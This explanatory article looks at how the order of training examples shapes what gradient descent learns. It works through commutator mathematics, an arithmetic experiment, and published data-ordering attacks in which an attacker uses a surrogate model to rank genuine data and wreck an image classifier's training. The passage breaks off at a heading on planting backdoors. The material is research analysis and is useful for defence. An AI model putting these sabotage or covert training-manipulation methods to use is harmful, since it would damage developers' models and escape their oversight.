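# The Order of Training Examples as a Means of Attacking or Aligning a Model

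## What does it mean to change only the order of training data?

The order of training data is the sequence in which a machine-learning model receives its examples. Most modern models, including the large language models behind chatbots, learn through many small corrections, and the correction each example produces depends on earlier corrections. Two models that start out identical and train on the same data can therefore end up different solely because they received the data in different orders.

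Practitioners have mostly treated the effect of data order as noise and shuffled the data to deal with it. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) made it a security question by showing that someone who controls only the supply of genuine data to a model can slow or wreck its training. The effect also matters for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the values and behaviour their developers intend. If a bad order can harm a model, a good one might improve it, and either might change what the model prefers without anyone noticing. Judging such claims requires checking exactly what changed, because many experiments on "ordering" also repeat or drop data.

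### Batches, epochs and shuffling

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. At each step, the training program calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

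Doing this over the whole dataset at every step would cost far too much. Instead the program takes a small group of examples, a batch, and makes one update from the average of their gradients:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η gₖ

Here θₖ stands for the weights before the update and gₖ for the average gradient of batch k at those weights. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move. A high learning rate lets each batch overwrite more of the changes from earlier batches, and developers commonly lower the rate towards the end of training.

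An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers trained models for five epochs on 200,000 strings of parentheses. A single number, the "shuffle seed", fixed the order of the strings within each epoch. By changing that seed, an experimenter can repeat a training run and change only the order of the examples.

The standard practice is to shuffle training data into a fresh random order. The mathematical justification is that if every batch is equally likely to come next, the batch gradient equals the gradient of the full dataset on average, although Shumailov and colleagues point out that any single batch's gradient can be far from that average. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, traces the practice to classical statistics, where assuming random order makes proofs tractable, and argues that researchers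 have only shown it to be good enough for learning, not that it is the best option. Large training runs fetch their data through several layers of storage and software, and Shumailov and colleagues observe that engineers rarely test whether the resulting order is really random.

On a larger scale, developers train language models in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents one such sequence in full. Pretraining taught the team's largest model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. Midtraining continued the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data. Post-training then used reinforcement learning, in which a verifier scores the model's attempts at a task and the updates favour the successful ones, followed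 by fine-tuning on demonstrations. Post-training elsewhere often includes instruction tuning on sample requests paired with good replies, and safety training meant to make the model decline harmful requests.

### Order alone

Changing only the order of training data means using every example the same number of times but in a different sequence. LeDoux applies this condition to every ordering in the arithmetic experiment described below.

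Six film reviews can illustrate the difference between changing only the order of training data and changing something else about it. Suppose reviews A, B and C are labeled "positive", D, E and F are labeled "negative", and the program trains for one epoch in batches of two.

| Intervention | Batches, in sequence | Order alone? |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original run) | A D, then B E, then C F | – |
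| Permuting batches | C F, then A D, then B E | Yes |
| Regrouping examples into different batches | A B, then C D, then E F | Yes |
| Repeating or omitting examples | A D, then A E, then C F | No: A comes twice, B never |
| Altering examples | A D, then B E, then C F with F's label flipped | No: the data changed |

Permuting batches leaves the contents of each batch unchanged. Regrouping examples changes more, because it alters the averages from which the program computes its updates. In the table, the regrouped epoch starts with an all-positive batch and ends with an all-negative one. Swapping A and D within their shared batch would have no effect apart from rounding errors, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms.

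Regrouping can be classed with permuting because neither changes the loss being minimised. If the weights stayed frozen for the whole epoch, the three batch gradients would add up to the same total in the original, permuted and regrouped runs, since each example contributes once and equally. Repeating A and dropping B changes that total, because the program is then minimising a different loss, in which A counts double and B does not count at all. Any effect on the model could come entirely from the new loss rather than from the order.

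Shumailov and colleagues divide their attacks in nearly the same way, into batch reordering, batch reshuffling and batch replacement. Replacement can repeat or omit data points. It counts as a "data-ordering attack" in the usual sense because it alters no example, but it can change more than the order, so its results are weaker evidence about the effect of order than you would expect from the name.

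Changing only the order means keeping the number of times each example is used the same over the whole run, but not necessarily within each epoch. An experimenter could therefore move all five exposures of an example into the final hour and still have changed only the order. If training stops before the data runs out, however, the order also determines which examples are left out. This affects curricula, which are deliberate orders of training data, classically from easy to hard. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), some language models on an easy-to-hard curriculum performed best partway through, before reaching the hardest material. To test whether the order or the omission of hard material had helped, the researchers trained again on only the data used up to that point, this time shuffled. This beat ordinary training on all the data, so omission explained part of the gain. Training on the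 same subset in curriculum order did better still, so order explained the rest.

Not every study can isolate the effect of order. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) trained models on artificial sentences from shortest to longest, but mixed 5% of each earlier portion into every later one so that the models would not forget it. This precaution is sensible, but it means the curriculum differs from the shuffled run in repetition as well as order.

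### A learner for which order makes no difference

A useful standard of comparison is a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis it considers. When evidence comes in, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood, meaning the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Multiplication gives the same result in any order (3 × 5 = 5 × 3), so the final probabilities don't depend on the order of the evidence.

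Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. One learner sees heads, heads, tails (HHT) and another sees tails, heads, heads (THH). For the weighted coin, the first learner calculates ½ × ¾ × ¾ × ¼ and the second ½ × ¼ × ¾ × ¾, and both get 9/128. For the fair coin, both get ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 8/128. After rescaling the two results to sum to 1, each learner gives the weighted coin a probability of 9/17, about 0.53.

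| Probability that the coin is weighted | After toss 1 | After toss 2 | After toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHT | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| THH | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

So the two learners end in exact agreement despite disagreeing sharply along the way. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, proves the general result and works through a larger example based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A hypothetical psychologist collects data over three days. The number of participants who deliver what they believe is a severe electric shock is 1 of 10 on the first day, 17 of 20 on the second and 8 of 10 on the third. After the first day, the psychologist's average estimate of the share who obey is about 10%. If the days were reversed, it would be about 43% at that point. Both orders lead to the same final distribution, with an average of 53%.

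The coin example assumes exchangeability, which means that the learner gives a sequence the same probability however its items are rearranged. Tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias satisfy this assumption. Reason alone does not require it, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, because the order can itself be evidence. Someone who sees a coin alternate HTHTHT for twenty tosses will reasonably suspect a pattern and expect H next, but would not expect this after a jumbled sequence with the same number of heads.

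In a shuffled training set, the order of the examples is not evidence about anything, because a random number generator chose it. An ideal learner would therefore learn the same thing from any shuffle. Gradient descent does not guarantee this, because it computes each gradient at the parameters produced by the previous update. Even a Bayesian program's result can depend on the order if the program replaces its exact probabilities with a simpler approximation after each portion of data, because the approximation errors then depend on which portion came first.

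### Within a dataset and between datasets

Fine-grained order is the sequence of examples or batches within one dataset. Stage order is the sequence of whole training phases, such as pretraining before instruction tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses the same contrast in describing midtraining as a coarse curriculum that orders bodies of data instead of individual examples. The two kinds of order need separate treatment because the evidence about them is very different in kind.

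Experiments on fine-grained order can be well controlled, and in ordinary language-model training they tend to find modest effects. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports 45 new pretraining runs, nine at each of five model sizes, that varied both the starting weights and the data order. Apart from some outliers, training went much the same way in every run. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), one linguistic curriculum raised accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average. The smallest models gained most, the largest (410 million parameters, small by current standards) gained nothing, and there was no general improvement in accuracy.

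The effects of training stage look bigger, but they are much harder to attribute to order. When Liu and colleagues put code into the midtraining mix of a one-billion-parameter model, its loss on a later Python task fell from 2.174 to 1.888. The comparison model received general web text instead of code, so the two runs used different data. A study could avoid this problem by swapping two stages and keeping every example, but stages usually differ in more than their data. In *K2-Horizon*, the learning rate drops to a tenth of its peak during the first part of midtraining, and reinforcement learning replaces next-token prediction with a score for success. An example moved to another stage may therefore produce a smaller update or serve a different objective. The cleanest design would exchange the data of two stages that share an objective and leave the learning-rate schedule unchanged.

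### What would count as evidence about values

A model's learned values are the stable preferences that its behaviour shows across situations, including ones it was not trained on. Most experiments on data order do not measure these values. LeDoux trained networks on arithmetic with remainders, and two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy on new problems, while constantly reshuffling the same examples led to 0.30%. Order strongly affected what the networks learned and how fast, but arithmetic does not involve preferences. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring values. It reports that a classifier could tell apart the outputs of models that differed only in data order, but the difference was one of style and grew fainter as training went on from 10 billion to a trillion tokens.

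Models with equal accuracy on one test can still differ greatly. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned a hundred copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Some copies had picked up on syntax, while others were mostly matching words. Order may not explain all of this variation, because the copies also differed in the random starting weights of their final layer, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

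Such confounds are hard to remove. The speech-recognition models in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) started from the same weights, so the random seed affected them mainly through data order and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Across six seeds, error rates differed by 0.04 points on familiar speech and by 8.57 points on unfamiliar recordings. The researchers declined to call order the only remaining cause because they had not forced the hardware to add numbers in the same sequence each time.

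A persuasive experiment on values would need that kind of control, plus a test on which two preferences would lead to different answers. The parentheses study includes a small test of this kind. Its models could learn either that brackets must nest properly or only that there must be equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the researchers distinguished the two rules with strings that had equal numbers but did not nest. An experiment on values could train two models, in different orders, on the same examples, in which the honest answer is always also the welcome one. It would then ask both models questions to which the true answer is unwelcome. If one model flatters and the other does not, over many topics, and both give the right fact when the question is neutral, then they differ in their preferences rather than their knowledge.

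One such pair of models would be weak evidence, because two random shuffles may also produce models that disagree. The experimenter would have to train on each order from many starting points and show that the chosen order shifts the preference in a predicted direction, and by more than it varies between random shuffles.

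## Why does order change what gradient descent learns?

Order matters in gradient descent because each update changes the parameters used to compute the next gradient. For two batches, a short calculation gives the size of the effect and shows why random shuffling usually keeps it small and why long runs of similar data can make it large.

### Swapping two batches

Let A and B be the batches. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on A, and let H_A be the Hessian of that loss, which describes its curvature as the rate at which the gradient changes as each weight increases. For a model with a single weight, the loss is a curve, the gradient is its slope, and the Hessian is the rate at which the slope changes.

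Suppose training starts at weights θ and uses A first. With learning rate η, the first update moves the weights by −ηg_A. The second update needs B's gradient at this new position. That gradient differs from its value at θ by roughly its rate of change times the distance moved, or −ηH_B g_A. Taking a step along the corrected gradient gives the final position, and the reverse order works in the same way:

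A then B: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

All gradients and Hessians here are the ones at θ, and the formulas leave out terms in η³ and higher powers. The two results agree except in their last terms. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in brackets is the commutator, or Lie bracket, of the two updates. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (Dherin, 2023) derived it for consecutive batches. When it is zero, following A's gradient and then B's in very small steps leads to the same place as following B's first. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tested the formula on small image-recognition networks. For learning rates up to 0.01, the measured gap was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted gap.

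### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has only one weight, w, and its loss is ½(w − 1)² on A and ½(w + 1)² on B. The loss on A is lowest at w = 1, the loss on B at w = −1, and their average at w = 0. The slopes are w − 1 and w + 1, and both curvatures equal 1. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

If A comes first, its slope is −1 and the update moves w to 0.1. B's slope there is 1.1 instead of 1, so the next update subtracts 0.11 and w ends at −0.01. If B comes first, w goes to −0.1 and then to +0.01. The formula gives the same gap: 0.1² × (1 × (−1) − 1 × 1) = −0.02. The later batch has slightly more influence in both cases because the earlier update moves w further from the later batch's minimum, where the later batch's slope is steeper.

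The gap can become much larger over a longer run. The table shows where w ends after fifty updates on A and fifty on B, in different orders.

| Order of the 100 updates | Final w |
|---|---|
| Fifty A, then fifty B | −0.99 |
| Fifty B, then fifty A | +0.99 |
| A, B, A, B, … | −0.05 |
| B, A, B, A, … | +0.05 |
| Random shuffle | 0 on average, typically about 0.2 away |

Every update in this example keeps nine tenths of the current weight and adds or subtracts 0.1, so any earlier difference shrinks by a tenth at each later step. Swapping the last two updates changes the final weight by 0.02, while the same swap with fifty updates still to come changes it by only 0.0001. Under strict alternation, neither batch is used twice in a row, and after reaching 0.1 on the first step the weight settles into moving between about −0.05 and +0.05.

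Reordering long blocks changes the final weight far more than a small swap does, because the effects of individual swaps add up. Turning fifty As followed by fifty Bs into the reverse order takes 2,500 swaps of neighbouring updates, and each moves the final weight in the same direction, for a total of 1.98. Lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of small swaps much more than the effect of reordering blocks. At a rate of 0.01, a single swap has a hundredth of its former effect, but the two block orders still give final weights of −0.16 and +0.16.

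With one weight and constant curvature, the commutator's size is the product of the two curvatures and the distance between the two minima. Order therefore has no effect if A and B have the same minimum, and its effect grows as their minima get further apart.

### From two steps to a whole training run

Kwapong's main experiments show a similar contrast in real networks. The networks learned to tell apart one pair of handwritten digits, such as 0 and 1, and then trained on another pair for several hundred steps. Accuracy on the first pair fell by 35 percentage points on average when both tasks used the same two outputs, because the second task changed what those outputs meant. It fell by 1.3 points when each task had its own outputs. Both setups used a block order, but the tasks conflicted much more when they shared outputs.

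The commutator describes two small steps, so it may not predict the result of hundreds. Kwapong measured it during the first 20 steps on the second task and compared it with how much order eventually changed the loss on the first task. On three image datasets where the networks had learned the first task well, the rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.83 (1 would mean a perfect ranking). For a network that reached only 78% accuracy on its tasks, the correlation was 0.03 in one setting and 0.29 in the other. The early measurement can therefore help identify which tasks will clash, but only under certain conditions, which someone has to check.

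Other researchers use the commutator to choose orders. *Commute Your Domains* uses it to find points in training where changing the order of two kinds of data would lower a chosen loss. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* takes a few measurements near the starting model, estimates which dataset in each pair should come first, and combines these comparisons into a full schedule. Its tests include language-model adaptation and instruction tuning.

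The commutator can also be calculated for individual examples, and the forum post *the training example lie bracket* reports doing so for pairs of them on an actual network with a reasonable amount of compute. The features that depended most on order tended to be ones for which the loss function modelled probabilities badly. The post hypothesizes that the bad modelling caused the dependence. If so, a large commutator could sometimes point to a flaw in the training objective.

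### Why shuffling mostly cancels the effect

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that an epoch of small updates equals one large step on the whole dataset, apart from terms in η² and higher, where η is the learning rate. The η² terms depend on order. Each pair of batches contributes one such term, which multiplies the later batch's Hessian by the earlier batch's gradient. Swapping batches A and B changes their term, and the difference between the two versions is called a commutator. A random shuffle is as likely to put A before B as after it, so the commutators' contribution averages to zero.

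Each epoch still has a particular order and ends slightly away from the average. With fresh shuffles, these deviations point in unrelated directions and add up like a random walk, so after 100 epochs their total is only about 10 times as large as one deviation. If the same order repeats and keeps pushing in the same direction, the total is 100 times as large as one deviation. LeDoux compares the two cases to waves that cancel or reinforce each other.

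Shuffling cancels the effects of order only on average, so runs still vary, as the shuffled row of the table shows. Smith and colleagues describe an order that removes this variation at the η² level, in which the model trains on the batches once and then again in reverse. In the one-weight example, the weight ends at 0.002 after A, B, B, A and at −0.018 after A, B, A, B.

Researchers often find that shuffling the examples and using each once per epoch trains a model faster than drawing them at random with repeats, but *Random Reshuffling is Not Always Better* constructs a learning task and algorithm for which drawing with repeats does better. *Training in reverse* (Avelin, Karlsson and Mazzawi, 2025) studies an alternative called backward-SGD, which restarts from the initial weights whenever a new batch arrives and applies all the batches so far, newest first. The last steps have the most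 influence, and they always use the same oldest batches, so the result settles down. Replaying every batch takes a lot of computation, but the method illustrates how much of the jitter in ordinary training comes from the most recent batches.

### Order as an implicit regulariser

A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that makes training favour some solutions over others, such as ones with small weights. An implicit regulariser has a similar effect although nobody has added it to the loss. Averaging the results of A then B and B then A produces one. The commutator drops out, but this remains:

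½η²(H_B g_A + H_A g_B)

This is ½η² times the gradient of g_A · g_B, which is large when the two batch gradients are long and point the same way. Both orders therefore give the weights the same slight push towards values where the two gradients point in similar directions.

Smith and colleagues carried out the same averaging for a whole epoch of m batches. They compared the average result with gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. The average stays close to a gradient flow, but on a slightly different loss:

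original loss + (η/4m) × (sum of the squared lengths of the m batch gradients)

The extra term penalises weights at which individual batches have large gradients, even if those gradients cancel in the average. A model with such weights does well on the whole dataset only because the batches' gradients oppose each other. Smith and colleagues also deliberately added the term to the loss and found that it could improve test accuracy at small learning rates.

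This result describes the average over all orders, and Smith and colleagues stress that it doesn't describe individual runs. Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, extended the analysis to losses with much stronger curvature. Beneventano's regulariser is also an average over random batches, so LeDoux overstates the work by citing it as proof that each permutation of the data has its own regulariser. For a fixed sequence, Beneventano gives only a formula for how far the run departs from one that uses the full dataset at every step. In that formula, the curvature of each intervening batch changes the effect of an earlier one, just as each update in the one-weight example multiplies earlier differences by 0.9.

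*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (Rosca and Deisenroth, 2023) derives a regulariser for a particular sequence of batches. One of its terms favours weights at which each batch's gradient lines up with the gradients of all the batches before it. Reordering the batches changes which ones come before which, so it changes the regulariser and, in this sense, which solutions are favoured.

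However, Rosca and Deisenroth's term depends on the weights at the start of the sequence, and it is accurate only if the learning rate times the number of steps is small. Beneventano lists this product for one epoch of several common image-recognition set-ups, and in most of them it ranges from about 1 to several hundred. Such a formula therefore cannot predict what a given order will do over a full training run.

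### Momentum and Adam

Most large networks train with optimisers that also use earlier gradients. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum in which older gradients count for less. If the sum in the one-weight example keeps 90% of its previous value at each step, training on A then B ends at +0.08 instead of −0.01. The earlier batch now has the larger effect because A's gradient contributes to both updates and B's only to the second.

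This gap is proportional to η rather than η², but much of it is temporary, because B's gradient keeps contributing to later steps. Both batches also influence the parameter values at which the program computes many later gradients. The simple commutator therefore no longer fully describes what a swap does.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight, which shrinks when that weight's recent gradients have been large. With the default settings, momentum averages gradients over roughly the last 10 steps, while the step sizes depend on an average of squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000. A batch with unusually large gradients can therefore reduce the effect of batches that arrive hundreds of steps later. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the analysis of implicit regularisation to Adam with small batches.

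LeDoux argues that momentum favours consistent orders. If successive gradients share a direction, their running sum grows in that direction, while unrelated gradients partly cancel. In the experiment below, Adam's updates were on average between 58 and 246 times as large as plain gradient steps would have been, and the two orders that led to success had the largest ratios. This fits the argument, but successful learning could also have caused the large ratios, since Adam enlarges its steps when gradients become small.

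### LeDoux's arithmetic experiment

The effect of order should be greatest when the same order repeats many times. LeDoux tested this in March 2026 by training small transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, on the same data in four different orders. The task was addition modulo 9,973, where sums wrap around after 9,972, so 9,970 + 10 gives 7. The training set held 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, and the test set held a million others. Each order used every training pair once per epoch. The models trained with a version of Adam until they reached 99.5% accuracy on the test set or completed 5,000 epochs.

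| Order | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stride: sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, then by the number itself; same every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| Fixed random: one random shuffle, repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| Reshuffled: a new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by answer; same every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

The reshuffled model memorised its training pairs but hardly generalised. The model with sorted answers did no better than chance even on the pairs it had trained on. Each of its batches covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers, and the next batch covered different ones, so no update was based on a balanced sample of the task.

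Order also affected which solution the network found. A network can do modular addition by placing the numbers around circles and adding angles. A circle's frequency is the number of times the numbers go around it, and many sets of frequencies work. In the stride model, the strongest frequency by the third epoch was 101, which is 9,973 divided by the stride of 99, rounded. It was also 101 with five other random seeds, even though the seeds changed both the starting weights and the choice of training pairs. When LeDoux changed the stride to 50 and 150, the strongest frequencies became 199 and 66, which again equal 9,973 divided by the stride, rounded.

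No individual training pair contains information about the stride, so the networks must have learned it from the order of the pairs. This is stronger evidence that order shapes a model than the accuracy scores are, because the scores alone could mean that one order reaches the same solution faster.

LeDoux also estimated how much of the gradient depends on order. After recording the average gradient over an actual epoch, LeDoux returned to the weights from the start of that epoch, ran three differently shuffled epochs, and averaged their gradients. The part of the actual gradient that pointed in this averaged direction counted as "content", and the rest as "ordering". Ordering made up about 85% of the total: 83% for stride, 84% for fixed random, 87% for reshuffled and 89% for sorted answers.

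The 85% figure is a share of the gradient's squared length in a single epoch, so it doesn't mean that order determines 85% of what a model learns. It was as high for the reshuffled model, where most of the ordering part cancelled over time, as for the two successful ones. Some of the "ordering" part may also come from dropout, a separate source of randomness in the models' training.

A second measurement in the same work is weaker than it looks. LeDoux reports that the content term and the order-dependent term are almost identical at each step, differing only by the small gradient. But the procedure estimates only the order-dependent term directly and obtains the content term by adding the observed gradient to it, so the two terms must be nearly identical whenever the estimate is much larger than the gradient.

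### How far the arithmetic result extends

The task favours fixed orders. LeDoux explains that because the numbers wrap round, almost any repeated sequence contains some frequencies that help to solve it. This is why even an arbitrary shuffle worked when it stayed the same. Most tasks have no such link between the order of the data and the form of the solution, so a fixed shuffle might merely keep updating the model in an unhelpful direction.

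The advantage was also much smaller on an easier version of the task. With the modulus reduced to 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, training succeeded with stride, fixed random and reshuffled orders, so order made the difference between success and failure only when the data were very sparse. The fixed random order needed 9% to 32% fewer epochs than reshuffling, depending on the strength of weight decay, a regulariser that shrinks the weights.

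Another problem is that a fixed order keeps the same examples together in each batch, while reshuffling regroups them every epoch. LeDoux treats grouping and sequence together and leaves separating them to future work. An experimenter could separate them by fixing the batches and shuffling only their sequence. If a model trained this way also succeeded, the stable batches would explain its success.

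LeDoux also ran some orders more times than others. The fixed random and stride orders were each run with six seeds, and all six fixed random runs and five of the stride runs succeeded within 700 epochs. The full-sized reshuffled and sorted versions were run with one seed each, and the detailed gradient measurements came from one seed per order. The code and trained weights are public, but there seems to be no independent replication.

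LeDoux cites some evidence from more ordinary tasks. GraB, an algorithm by Lu and colleagues, uses gradients from earlier epochs to choose the next order. It trained models faster than reshuffling did on standard image and language tasks. LeDoux also cites Rajput and colleagues, who proved that the advantage of the best order over a random one can range from exponential to zero, depending on the type of function being minimised.

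The main obstacle to extending this result to large language models is that their training involves little repetition. The successful arithmetic models went through the same sequence hundreds of times, whereas pretraining usually passes over most of its data once or a few times, so the small effect of fine-grained order has little chance to build up. A training stage can have a large effect without repetition because it is a long block of similar data.

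## What can an attacker do who controls only the order?

An attacker who controls only the order of the training data can keep a small image classifier from learning, if training repeats the data many times. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021, and their experiments are still the main evidence. They also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, but to do so they had to choose which examples the model received as well as when. Later attacks that change only the order have done much less damage, and nobody appears to have published one against a large language model.

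### Who could change the order and nothing else

Shumailov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide code in the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the storage manager of a computing cluster, the sampling software, or the part of the pipeline that fetches batches in advance. In a large project, different organisations may control these components.

A white-box attacker has access to the model and can calculate its loss on any example. A black-box attacker cannot see the model and knows nothing about the dataset beforehand, but sees each batch on its way to the trainer.

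A post on a statistics blog, *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), objects that anyone who can change the order should be able to change the data too. One reader replied with the counterexample of an AI that learns from Wikipedia and an attacker who changes only the order in which a program crawls the pages. The developer might check that every page was present and nothing had been added, and both checks would pass. Another reader suggested a small code change that sets a fixed random seed, which would look harmless in a review. That example is weaker, because a seed only picks one random shuffle, while the attacks described below need sorted data and a new ranking every epoch.

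Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024), in *BadSampler*, add that an attacker who controls only the order needs just read access to the data, which usually takes less privilege than write access. Still, code that can replace one batch with another on its way to the trainer could often replace it with an altered one. Concealment is a better reason to use only genuine data, because developers who compare the training examples with a clean copy will find no difference.

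### Ranking the data with a second model

The black-box attacker needs a way to tell which examples would do the most harm at a given moment. Shumailov and colleagues use a surrogate, a second and usually smaller model that the attacker trains alongside the real one. During the first epoch, the attack code passes every batch through unchanged, keeps a copy, and trains the surrogate on it. From the second epoch on, the code calculates the surrogate's loss on all the recorded data and sorts the data by that loss. It then gives the trainer its own sequence in place of the loader's batches.

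The surrogates in these experiments were much weaker than their targets. LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, stood in for ResNet-18, a far more accurate image classifier. Black-box attacks that regrouped examples still did as much damage as white-box ones.

Ideally, the attacker would directly manipulate the order-dependent η² term, which multiplies each batch's curvature by the gradients of earlier batches. This takes a lot of computation, so the attack uses the loss as a stand-in, because badly predicted examples tend to have large gradients. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this relationship may not hold for every loss function.

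They tried four orderings. The table shows how each one would arrange six batches, numbered from the lowest loss (1) to the highest (6).

| Ordering | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1 2 3 4 5 6 |
| High to low | 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 6 1 5 2 4 3 |
| Oscillating outward | 4 3 5 2 6 1 |

The attacker can apply each ordering to whole batches, which Shumailov and colleagues call batch reordering, or to individual examples before grouping them into batches, which they call batch reshuffling. The second name is confusing because "shuffling" usually means randomising, whereas here the attacker chooses the order. Reshuffling from low to high, for example, puts the examples with the lowest loss on the surrogate in the first batch of the epoch and those with the highest loss in the last.

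Reshuffling examples between batches is more powerful than reordering whole batches because it can make the batches differ more from each other. A random batch of 32 examples is a fair sample of the dataset, so the spread of batch averages is only about 18% (1/√32) of the spread of individual examples. Sorting the examples before batching them preserves most of the original spread.

Shumailov and colleagues derive a condition under which sorting is guaranteed to help the attacker. It applies to a model with one weight and small steps, when batch gradients follow a bell curve:

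σ/μ ≥ √π (M/m − 1)

Here μ is the average batch gradient, σ is the spread of the batch gradients around it, and m and M are the smallest and largest curvatures. If the condition holds, presenting the batches from the largest gradient to the smallest raises the expected value of the order-dependent term above its value for a random order. If curvature varies by 10%, σ must be at least 0.18 times μ. Reshuffling raises σ and leaves μ unchanged, so it meets the condition more easily than reordering does. The result shows only that the order-dependent term will grow, not that accuracy will fall.

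Shumailov and colleagues illustrated what goes wrong with a much simpler model, a straight line with two adjustable numbers, which they fitted to points scattered around y = 2x + 17. When they sorted the points by error and used one point per update, the two numbers kept oscillating around the right values. With four points per update, the oscillations shrank and the fit converged. So even a small, simple model can be vulnerable, and the vulnerability depends on how unrepresentative each batch is.

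### How much accuracy the attacks destroyed

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories. The ranges below cover the four orderings.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Batch reordering | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
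| Batch reshuffling | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

These figures understate the damage from reshuffling. Shumailov and colleagues recorded each model's results at its best epoch. For the reshuffled runs, that was the first epoch, when the attack code was still copying the data and had not begun reshuffling it. The 26–31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore roughly what a model achieves after one epoch of ordinary training. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers did no better than guessing.

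A developer would soon notice a classifier that only guesses. One of the blog's readers similarly says that people routinely monitor accuracy and would notice unusual changes in it. The attack may leave no trace in the data, but its effect on the model is easy to see, so it is better suited to sabotage or delay than to getting developers to accept a flawed model unknowingly.

The figures for reordering are harder to interpret. In an appendix, Shumailov and colleagues repeat the attacks with batches redrawn every epoch, as in ordinary training. Reordering then has little effect, and the model sometimes even improves, while reshuffling still does harm. They explain the difference by noting that redrawing changes which examples share a batch and also recalculates the random crops and rotations applied to the images.

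The second reason suggests that much of the damage from reordering had little to do with order. Data augmentation randomly crops and rotates each image every time the model receives it, which makes the image harder to memorise. In the main experiment, the attack code recorded the batches once and replayed them, so the model received identical crops for the rest of training. Losing augmentation should improve accuracy on training images and reduce it on new ones, and on CIFAR-10 training accuracy rose from 95.5% to more than 99% while test accuracy fell.

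Two other results also suggest that freezing the crops, rather than changing the order, caused most of the drop from 90.5% to about 79%. All four sequences gave nearly the same test accuracy, which would be odd if the sequence mattered much. Reordering also had no effect on the news classifier, whose training used no crops. Someone could settle the question by replaying frozen batches in random order and checking whether accuracy falls as much. Until then, the drop is poor evidence of what order alone can do. The reshuffling results are much stronger evidence, because the damage remained when the program redrew the crops.

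The training settings may also have made the attacks easier. The CIFAR-10 models used Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the default, and order matters more at higher learning rates. After trying many settings, Shumailov and colleagues found that the attacks worked as long as the learning rate was high enough and the surrogate kept learning without converging immediately.

### Attacking a single epoch

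An attacker may need to control only part of the training run. In another experiment, Shumailov and colleagues chose the order of the data in epoch 10 of 100 and left every other epoch random. The most damaging order filled each batch with images from a single class. It wiped out the model's progress, and the effects lasted for more than 90 epochs. Reordering whole batches from low to high loss did less damage but still left accuracy about 3% lower at epoch 100.

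Sorting by class requires no surrogate at all, only the labels. It also resembles the sorted-by-answer order that kept LeDoux's arithmetic network from learning.

This experiment is better evidence of a lasting effect than the reordering figures in the table, because the model received the full dataset in random order both before and after the attacked epoch. The 3% figure is less certain than the collapse, because the plot's error bars show how much accuracy varied between batches, not between repeated runs, and two ordinary runs can also end at slightly different accuracies.

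### Planting a backdoor with genuine examples

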